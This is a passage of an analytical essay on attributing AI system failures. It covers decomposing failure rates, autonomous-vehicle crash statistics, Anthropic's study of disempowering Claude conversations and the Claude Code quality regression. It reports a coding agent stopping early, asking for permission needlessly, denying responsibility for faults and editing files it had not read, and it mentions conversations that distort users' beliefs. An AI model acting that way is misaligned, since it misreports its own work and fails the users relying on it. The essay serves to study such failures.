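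The recorded cause also depends on when the incident is coded. An editor working from the reports of 17 July would have entered a cyberattack by an unknown party. A week later the editor would have named an autonomous agent, by September a misaligned model, and after reading Nguyen and colleagues perhaps a failure of supervision. The framework of Ezell and colleagues does not fully resolve this, because a manager's decision to continue a test does not clearly fit under system factors, contextual factors or cognitive errors. The aviation scheme they cite as a model has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influence.

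### The air traffic stoppage of 13 November 2026

People can also name AI as the suspected cause of a failure in which it played no part. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for about five hours. Earlier that week, it had expanded the use of SMART, an AI tool that helps air traffic controllers reduce delays, from Washington, DC, to the rest of the country. Tangermann (2026) pointed out the timing that same day in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*. When a reporter asked about SMART, Homeland Security chief Markwayne Mullin replied, "We're looking at that." The company behind the tool denied any connection.

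Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that by that evening the FAA had ruled out SMART and pointed to ageing equipment. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had led to a reboot, a crash and the outage (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). So a recent technical change did matter, but it wasn't the one that had been in the news.

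The AIID accepts alleged harms, so on the afternoon of the stoppage a submitter could have argued for including it. The entry would have listed an AI system, a date and thousands of affected passengers until somebody corrected it.

Investigators had better evidence than timing, because they recreated the fault in a laboratory, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Identifies Patches for Last Week's Flight-Grounding Router Issue* (2026). Even so, the official explanations that followed differ in emphasis. The contractor L3Harris blamed an upgrade at an Arkansas facility that caused problems with two routers, according to News 12's *Cause of nationwide FAA ground stop identified, contractor says* (2026). The head of the FAA blamed the faulty installation of a new router combined with a flaw in a fibre-optic line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad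 installation of new router* (2026).

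## Changes in who uses a system and for what

A complete log would include every failure, but its overall failure rate could still rise or fall while the model stayed the same. In the chatbot example, this would happen if more of the English conversations were medical. A team that watches only the overall rate sees failures cluster around a date and may look for a fault in whatever it released that month.

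### Separating the mix of use from the failure rates

A formula that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 divides a change in an overall rate into a part due to the mix of use and a part due to the rates within groups. The analyst needs each group's share of use and its failure rate, before and after the change:

change in overall rate = Σ (change in share × average rate) + Σ (average share × change in rate)

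"Average" here means the midpoint between the earlier and the later value. Suppose a high-risk topic grows from 10% to 20% of a chatbot's use while its failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, and the failure rate for all other topics stays at 0.1%.

| | Share before | Share after | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk topic | 10% | 20% | 2% | 3% |
| Everything else | 90% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
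| All use | 100% | 100% | 0.29% | 0.68% |

The overall rate rises by 0.39 percentage points. The shift in topic mix accounts for 0.24 points (0.10 × 2.5% for the high-risk topic, minus 0.10 × 0.1% for everything else). The change in rates accounts for the other 0.15 points (0.15 × 1 point), since only the high-risk topic's rate changed. Blaming the model for the whole increase would overstate its part by a factor of 2.6, even if the model caused all of the change within the topic.

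The midpoints matter because the two changes reinforce each other. If only the share had changed, the total would have risen by 0.19 points, and if only the rate had changed, by 0.10. The remaining 0.10 points come from the two changes happening together, and Kitagawa's formula splits them equally between mix and rates. Calculating the effect of mix at the old failure rates instead gives 0.19 points for mix and 0.20 for rates, while using the new rates gives 0.29 and 0.10. The total is 0.39 under all three methods, so anyone reporting only one breakdown should say which method they used.

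A stable overall failure rate can also hide an increase within one topic. If the high-risk topic's failure rate doubled from 2% to 4% while its share of use fell from 10% to 5%, the overall rate would rise only from 0.29% to 0.295%.

The rate part can still hide shifts within a group. Suppose the high-risk topic is medicine, where routine questions fail 1% of the time and questions about doses fail 5% of the time. If dose questions grow from a quarter of the topic to half of it, the topic's failure rate rises from 2% to 3% even though neither kind of question fails more often. If medicine is split into routine and dose questions, the formula assigns all 0.39 points to mix. Finer groups therefore give a better answer, until each contains too few failures to measure a rate. Splitting also can't account for differences that the log does not record.

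The formula also doesn't show why the mix changed. If a new model's warmer tone attracts people who want emotional support, the release caused the shift in use, and the mix is a mediator between the release and the failures. Subtracting the mix part would show whether the model handles the same requests worse, but it would understate how many failures the release caused.

### The rise in disempowerment in Claude conversations

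Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran into this problem when they measured *disempowerment potential* in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation. A conversation has this potential if it could lead users to believe something false, let the AI judge right and wrong for them, or hand over personal decisions. They call it potential because a transcript rarely shows a user's real values or what the user did afterwards.

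The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem, a potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of topics. Each percentage point of traffic that moved from software to relationships would add at least 0.07 percentage points to the overall rate.

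One week of data cannot show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Sharma and colleagues therefore studied changes over time in a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company keeps for longer. They drew about 42,857 for each month from October 2024 to October 2025, and 6,475 for part of November. In this sample, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs reached about 1% of interactions by August, then partly declined.

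The increase coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the models, partly because it built up over several months. The gradual rise is some evidence against the models being the cause, but it could also occur because users switch to new models at different times. Even in December 2025, Sonnet 4.5 accounted for only about 60% of the main sample. Splitting each month's interactions by model version would help test this explanation.

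Another possible explanation for the rise in disempowerment potential was a change in topics. The six topics with the most disempowerment potential, which include mental health and personal relationships, made up a growing share of the rated interactions, while software development declined. But disempowerment potential also became more common within those six topics, so the changing mix of topics cannot explain the whole rise. In Kitagawa's terms, the change in mix and the change within topics both contributed positively, but the comparison does not establish how much each contributed. A topic such as mental health and psychology can also cover both a student's essay on Freud and a person in crisis. If the balance between such conversations shifted, part of the rise within the topic was also a change in mix.

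Over about 14 months, the share of conversations about mental health was also correlated with the rate of disempowerment potential within them, at 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. A positive correlation could mean that users prefer such conversations and come back for more. But two series that both rise over a year will correlate whatever the reason, and Sharma and colleagues say they cannot rule out confounders.

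Among the factors that Sharma and colleagues expected to make disempowerment more likely, user vulnerability rose most. By November 2025, the judge model found moderate vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major life disruption, in about 4% of rated interactions. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users were in greater difficulty, had become more willing to talk about it, or whether more vulnerable people had begun giving ratings. They think the first explanation is unlikely, since there is no reason to expect the vulnerability of a whole population to follow such a trend. New models may also have changed who used Claude, how they behaved and who rated it. In that case, the release of a new model would be one of several interacting causes.

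Users choose which conversations to rate, and they may do so mainly when an answer is unusually good or bad. If this selection bias were constant, it would have little effect on the trend, but there are signs that users' behaviour changed. The share of ratings that were positive rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average, so a sample with more positive ratings would tend to contain more of them.

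The same decomposition can estimate how much this matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge model flagged 6% of interactions with a thumbs-up and 4% of those with a thumbs-down. The growth in positive ratings would then raise the overall rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. A change in why people rate could have a much larger effect. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, users have fewer basic errors to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month in one topic, of which 50 are disempowering and 300 are rated to complain about basic errors. If better models eliminate those errors and users stop rating those 300 conversations, the disempowering share rises from 5% to 7.1%, even though the number of disempowering conversations is still 50. This could explain the rise within high-risk topics only if the missing complaints came from those topics.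 Fewer complaints about broken code would only change the mix between topics.

The labels are a less likely explanation, because the same judge model rated conversations from every month. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The trend analysis counts only conversations rated moderate or higher, so an error of one level between mild and moderate can change whether a conversation is counted. But such errors would have to become more frequent over time to create a trend.

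A forum summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, reports that "the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is increasing over time". The evidence supports this only for conversations that users chose to rate. To extend it to all conversations, researchers would need random samples of all traffic from several months, which few people outside Anthropic could obtain. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions ran their own studies on Claude usage data. It also notes that the public datasets other researchers rely on lean towards casual use.

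### Tesla's Autopilot and the roads it drives on

Car crash statistics have a better measure of exposure, because researchers can count miles driven and often know the type of road. Tesla's Autopilot controls steering and speed together, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Starting in 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for miles driven per crash. Its cars appeared to crash much less often with Autopilot on than with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Readers could naturally infer that Autopilot prevented crashes.

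Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined the eleven quarters from July 2018 to March 2021. Cars using Autopilot averaged 43% fewer crashes per mile than cars using only active safety features. But a study of everyday driving had found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, compared with 30% of miles driven with only active safety features. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In a large American study of ordinary drivers, cars crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

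If *f* is the crash rate on freeways and *p* the share of miles driven there, the overall rate is:

overall rate = f × [p + 2.01 × (1 − p)]

The bracketed term is 1.07 for Autopilot and 1.71 for driving with active safety features alone. The difference in roads alone would make Autopilot's crash rate 37% lower, even if Autopilot had no effect on safety. Goodall used the formula to find *f* for each kind of driving, then recalculated both rates as if 28% of the miles had been on freeways, as in the national study. For the first quarter of 2021, the Autopilot rate rose from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles, while the rate for active safety features alone rose only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5.

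Adjustment reduced Autopilot's advantage, averaged over all eleven quarters, from 43% to 10%. The adjusted quarterly results ranged from a rate 32% lower in the first quarter of 2020 to one 9% higher in the last quarter of 2019.

The age of Tesla's drivers affects comparisons of their crash rates with the general public's. Fewer than 1% of the owners in a survey were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers, and drivers that young crash about twice as often per mile as the average driver. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The increase was about the same with and without Autopilot because Goodall had ages only for Tesla owners as a whole, so the adjustment doesn't help much in judging whether Autopilot itself is safer.

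The 10% figure depends on assumptions that Goodall sets out. The mileage shares came from a study of 28 vehicles, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, and much of the study took place around Boston. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, so even on the same road it may be running when the driving is easier.

The definition of a crash matters most. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, and says this covers nearly all crashes at about 12 miles per hour or more. The national study has no such category, so Goodall calculated the ratio of 2.01 from the nearest match, its severe and police-reportable crashes. For airbag deployments alone, the national study found 29 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 26 elsewhere. Using those rates in the same formula would not shrink Autopilot's advantage at all. They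 are based on only about nine crashes, too few to rely on, but Tesla's own rates without Autopilot, 37 to 63 crashes per 100 million miles, are much closer to them than to the national study's rate of 668 for severe and police-reportable crashes. The comparison should clearly account for road type, but the size of the correction is uncertain.

Tesla's own position is hard to test because the company has published crash rates without the underlying crash counts and mileages, and has changed the comparison group. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how the company revised its past reports in January 2023. Tesla said it had found events in which no restraint had deployed, crashes counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. It also merged driving with and without active safety features into one category, "not using Autopilot technology".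 Over the same eleven quarters, the revised figures put Autopilot's advantage at 62% instead of 43%, mostly because the comparison group's crash rate rose.

A merged rate must lie between the rates of the groups that went into it. In most quarters the revised rate was higher than both of the old ones, so Tesla must have changed more than the categories. In the second quarter of 2020 it did fall between them, which let Goodall calculate that about 86% of the miles without Autopilot would have to have been driven without active safety features. This is hard to believe because automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive, and a survey of cars at service departments found 93% of front crash prevention systems turned on. Goodall considers different definitions and missing data as explanations but cannot choose between them without more information from Tesla.

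### Matching Waymo with human drivers

Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless robotaxis for each city. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%.

The human figure is a benchmark that Waymo's researchers built to resemble its cars' driving. They take police-reported crashes and estimated mileage from the counties where the cars operate, keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways. Crash rates tend to be higher in dense districts, so they then weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, following *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon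 and colleagues) used this approach for the first 56.7 million miles and compared eleven types of crash separately. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have since published separate human crash rates for freeways, which will be needed for a fair comparison as Waymo drives on more freeways.

The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco could crash more often without any change in how it drove. Waymo's combined benchmark accounts for this difference by weighting each city by Waymo's mileage there.

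The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes qualified, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, a difference of 68%. Agreement between the two analyses varies by city:

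| | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo cars | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark | Difference according to Waymo | Difference in police-reportable crashes according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

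The analyses count different crashes over different periods, so they need not match. IIHS had a small sample in Austin, where Waymo began operating only in 2024. The San Francisco result is harder to explain, but Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If drivers in San Francisco leave many minor crashes unreported, the human crash rate there is too low and Waymo's advantage looks smaller than it is. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports Waymo's response that the IIHS study, which found 81% fewer injury crashes, confirmed the company's own earlier finding of 79% fewer.

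Waymo's benchmark also corrects for underreporting, assuming that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police. This national estimate may not fit every city. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%, so an error in the estimate could change the size of the advantage but would be unlikely to reverse it.

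The matching leaves out other factors. Waymo says that crash rates are generally higher late at night, but that it cannot adjust for the hour because the human mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as older cars. Waymo defends this by saying that it wants to measure how its cars affect current road safety. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, attentive driver in a new car needs a different comparison. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly provides it. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Comparable data on taxis and on sober drivers do not exist.

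Another dispute arises because robotaxis often drive without a passenger, and a crash is less likely to injure anyone when one of the vehicles is empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of driverless-car crashes above a fixed severity threshold injured someone, compared with 66% of comparable crashes between human drivers. When the driverless car was carrying a passenger, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity, although trips with passengers may also differ from empty trips in their routes and times. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by a similar 82%, even though its airbags work whether or not anyone is inside.

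Even the label "driverless" can indicate which company ran the car. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver in federal crash reports, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. Of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with "None" in that field, 455 were Waymo crashes, so a finding that seems to apply to driverless cars in general would be about Waymo.

Jang compared the mix of crash types because this requires no mileage data and so can include companies that do not publish it. Such comparisons can easily mislead readers about risk. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, reports that other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, so being hit from behind makes up almost twice as large a share of its crashes as of human drivers' crashes. An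 analyst with only the crash reports could wrongly conclude that robotaxis are unusually likely to be rear-ended.

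## Failures that coincide with a product change or a user setting

Failures can also cluster around a date because the company changed its product. Companies often change several parts of a product in the same week, and users tend to blame the change they noticed. They also tend to suspect settings they can see and choose.

The three investigations below concern quality and style, not safety. Programmers found that a coding agent had become careless, users of a chatbot got degraded answers, and a series of models mentioned goblins too often. The companies published unusually detailed accounts of the causes, and the same reasoning would apply to safety failures such as missing drug warnings.

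### What a before-and-after comparison needs

A before-and-after comparison subtracts the failure rate before a change from the rate after it. The difference is the effect of the change only if nothing else that affects failures shifted at around the same time. If two changes take effect together, the comparison gives only their combined effect.

If the changes start on different days, an analyst can in principle separate them by examining the days when only one was active. This is harder when each change reaches only part of the traffic. Suppose that 2% of sessions fail, and that a bug doubles the rate to 4%, but only in the 10% of sessions that users resume after a long break. The overall rate rises to 2.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst needs about 81,000 sessions from before the bug and as many from after it. About 1,100 resumed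 sessions from each period would be enough, but the analyst would first have to suspect that the problem was in resumed sessions.

### Who analysed Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands and writes out reasoning before it acts. According to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo filed a complaint about it on 2 April 2026 on GitHub, a site for sharing code and reporting faults. She is senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* describes how people identified her from her GitHub account.

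The complaint included a long statistical analysis, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits to Laurenzo. The data came from Ben Vanik, who works with her on IREE, an open-source compiler for AI programs. He published the analysis from his own account as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). In a Hacker News discussion started by Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny (bcherny), a user called noxa claimed authorship of the analysis and linked to a script on Vanik's account. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text, using logs of its own sessions with Vanik.

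Vanik was therefore both the investigator and the customer whose work had suffered, and the model under suspicion wrote up the findings. The text gives a total of 173 incidents of one kind, but its breakdown by category adds up to 149 and its daily counts add up to 176. It also lists 5 p.m. as the hour with the least reasoning, although its figure for 7 p.m. is lower.

### The case against hidden reasoning

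Vanik's data covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (individual actions such as reading or editing a file) from 30 January to 1 April 2026. During that time, Anthropic stopped showing users the agent's reasoning. The share of reasoning that was hidden rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58.4% on 8 March and 100% on 12 March. Complaints about worse work also began on 8 March.

The logs contain several signs that the agent had become less careful:

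| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik had also written a script that intervened when the agent tried to stop early, asked for permission needlessly or denied responsibility for a fault. The script intervened 173 times after 8 March and never before that date.

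Vanik argued that an agent with less room to reason edits files without reading them and settles for the easiest fix. In the bcherny discussion, he accused Anthropic of varying the amount of reasoning with server load and hiding the reasoning text so that nobody would notice.

Some of Vanik's own figures don't fit the idea that hiding the reasoning made the work worse. Each block of reasoning has a signature, a string of characters that stays in the log even when the text is hidden. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971, so Vanik could estimate how much the model had reasoned after its reasoning was hidden.

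| | Estimated median length of reasoning | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January–8 February | 2,200 characters | None |
| Late February | 720 characters | None |
| 1–5 March | 560 characters | 1.5% on the last day |
| From 12 March | 600 characters | All |

The estimated length of the reasoning had already fallen by 67% before Anthropic hid any of it, and was slightly greater once all of it was hidden than just before. File reads per edit also fell, from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. Over four-fifths of their overall drop from 6.6 to 2.0 came before 8 March. Hiding the reasoning could not have caused a decline that had already happened, though it could have concealed it.

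The script's record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Vanik added each phrase to the script's list after the agent had used it in an incident, and the analysis describes the script as unnecessary during the good period. If the script wasn't running then, a count of zero doesn't show that the behaviour was absent.

### Changes in the user's own work

Vanik was also using Claude Code differently by March. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. In early March he expanded to five to ten or more sessions at a time, across ten projects. His requests to the model rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while the number of prompts he typed barely changed. The analysis estimates that the expansion accounts for a 5- to 10-fold rise, and that failed attempts and corrections account for the rest.

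That estimate depends on a February count that is probably too low. Vanik typed 5,608 prompts that month, and each should have produced at least one request, but the logs contain only 1,498 requests. If some records are missing, the true increase was smaller than 80-fold. The quality measures also have little baseline data. Most of the January logs had been deleted, and the share of edits to unread files in the good period is based on only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 for 8–23 March.

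More sessions and different projects change the mix of use. The busiest project in March was a system for coordinating many agents, while the February work was on a compiler, and the two may need different amounts of reading before each edit. Kitagawa's formula, applied to projects instead of topics, would separate out the effect of the shift between projects, but not the effect of changes within a project, such as delegating the reading to helper agents.

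The evidence that reasoning varied with server load is weaker still. Before Anthropic hid the reasoning, the highest hourly median signature length was 2.6 times the lowest. Afterwards the ratio was 8.8, but that depends on the 1 a.m. figure, which comes from just 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which has 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6 again. Reasoning was about 18% shorter outside working hours. That fits rationing at busy times only if evenings were busier than the working day, which the analysis suggests but does not show.

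### Cherny's reply and the three confirmed causes

Writing on Hacker News as bcherny, Cherny called the hiding of the reasoning "a UI-only change", meaning it affected only the display. He noted that stored transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, which could mislead anyone analysing them. To explain the earlier fall, he pointed to two other changes. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had introduced *adaptive thinking*, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each step. On 3 March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort level from high to medium.

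Later in the same discussion, Cherny read five transcripts from another user. All had run at high effort, so the new default could not explain their faults. In the steps where the model had invented facts, such as a version number, it had done no reasoning, while the steps with long reasoning were correct. This is better evidence than a comparison between months, because the user and the effort level were the same in both. But it comes from a handful of conversations, and the steps in which the model chooses to reason may differ from the rest in other ways. The user then turned adaptive thinking off and reported similarly poor results, though another user said that turning it off had made a huge difference.

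On 23 April, Anthropic published its findings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes:

| Change | In effect | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Those using the default with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Those resumed after an hour's break with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
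| Instruction to write less | 16–20 April | Those with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

The bug came from an attempt to make resuming a session cheaper. After an hour without activity, Claude Code was supposed to clear the session's older reasoning once, but it did so again at every later turn. The agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself.

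Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug. An unrelated experiment was running on the company's internal servers, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Confirming the cause took more than a week.

The instruction to write less limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) and measured the effect of each removal on a wider set of tests. On one test, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Comparing user reports from before and after 16 April could not have isolated the instruction's effect, because Opus 4.7 came out on the same day.

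Anthropic says the three changes together looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because each reached different traffic on a different schedule. In early March, the lower default arrived on the 4th, the hiding of reasoning spread between the 5th and the 12th, and Vanik was expanding his own use. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) recounts that another user, Sean Swanson, found a fourth change in this period by examining 119,866 requests. From 6 March, Claude Code began storing much of a session's context for five minutes instead of an hour, which mainly affected how quickly users reached their limits. Comparing Vanik's work before and after 8 March would combine the effects of all four.

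An analyst could isolate the effect of hiding the reasoning because users could switch the display back on. The analyst would compare how quality changed over the same weeks for users who did and did not do so, a method called difference-in-differences. Probably only Anthropic has enough logs from both groups.

### The decline in February

None of the three confirmed causes was in effect in February, when the estimated length of reasoning fell by 67% and file reads per edit fell by more than half. Adaptive thinking fits the timing, since reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the week after. But it was introduced with a new model, so Vanik's earlier sessions must have used an older one. The drop from his baseline may therefore reflect a difference between models, and a new model's shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse. He may also have been working on different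 projects. Anthropic's findings do not list adaptive thinking as a cause, so part of the decline remains unexplained.

*Thinking Depth Regression* treated adaptive thinking as central. An update, added after Anthropic published its findings, says that "specific causal stories were overfit to accurate behavioral data". The update may overcorrect by attributing the change in storage time that Swanson found to the bug that discarded reasoning. That bug began on 26 March, 20 days after the storage time changed, and the same write-up reports that an Anthropic employee had confirmed the storage change was intentional.

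Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that many users went on believing that Anthropic was rationing computing power. The company told her that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it has said that it never purposely degrades its models. Knowing the three confirmed causes cannot settle this dispute, which is about Anthropic's motive. Medium effort, less stored reasoning and shorter answers would all reduce the computing a session needs, at least if they worked as planned. Anthropic gives other reasons for them, including long waits and the cost to users of resuming a session. An engineer can repair the faults without knowing the motive, but it may matter to customers deciding whether to trust the company.

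Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode to support the view that the quality of Claude's code had dropped. Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-percentage-point gap between two models is no evidence that either got worse during March.

### Three server bugs in 2025

Anthropic had faced similar complaints the year before. From early August 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had gotten worse, and some suspected that the company was deliberately throttling the model when demand was high. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* denies this and attributes the reports to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

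One failure was a routing error that began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. At first, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers, and the share grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. That figure can be higher than 16% because it is a share of users, not requests.

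The routing was also "sticky", meaning after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 users each send 50 messages, and the system misroutes 400 of the 50,000 messages (0.8%). If it misrouted each message independently, about 330 users would get at least one bad answer, and most of those would get only one or two. If routing were completely sticky, 8 users would get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 would get none. Anthropic's system was somewhere between these two cases.

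Sticky routing can make an irrelevant trait look important. Suppose that 20% of the 1,000 users write in Swahili, and that 4 of the 8 unlucky users do. The log then contains 200 bad answers in Swahili, when 80 would be expected. An analyst who treated the 400 bad answers as independent events would rule out chance. But only 8 users were drawn, and at least 4 of them would write in Swahili about 6% of the time. The analyst should count affected users or conversations, not messages.

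It also explains why users contradicted one another. Someone on the right server could try the same request many times and find nothing wrong, while another user saw repeated failures. The share of requests affected also varied between providers. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, about one-ninetieth of the share in the worst hour on Anthropic's own systems. Anyone comparing the two could have concluded that Anthropic gave its direct customers an inferior model.

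Negative reports spiked on 29 August, the day of what seemed a standard adjustment, but the routing error was already more than three weeks old. Anyone relying on the timing of the complaints would have identified the wrong change, or at least only part of the cause. Reversing the adjustment might have reduced the number of misrouted requests without removing the error. Anthropic says that it did not immediately connect the spike with the adjustment.

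Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August, before anyone had found the first. One was a faulty configuration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. The model was unchanged, and engineers fixed the fault by rolling back the configuration, but an investigator who saw only these answers might have looked for a problem in the model's multilingual training data.

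The other bug was in how the system picks the next token. The model assigns each possible token a probability, and the system chooses at random among the most likely ones. Because some calculations used different levels of numerical precision, parts of the system could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the system could drop the top token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault. A fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the hardware processes together).

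This fault changed with details that seemed irrelevant, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Busy servers may process larger batches, so a bug like this could make failures vary with the time of day. Users would see the pattern they expected from throttling even if nobody had deliberately reduced the model's quality.

The first public explanation covered only Opus 4.1. In a status notice quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic blamed an update to its serving software for 56.5 hours of degraded answers from 25 to 28 August. Opus 4.0 turned out to have the same problem, and the later account covers several other models and weeks of faults.

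Anthropic confirmed that the token-selection bug affected Haiku 3.5, and later found matching user reports about Opus 3. It suspected that the bug also affected some Sonnet 4 requests, but never reproduced it on that model and rolled back the code as a precaution. Sonnet 4 also had the other two bugs, which were fixed on 2 and 4 September, so a later improvement would not show whether the token-selection bug had ever affected it.

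### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality setting.

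Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. To compare the frequency of mentions with and without the setting, one divides each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

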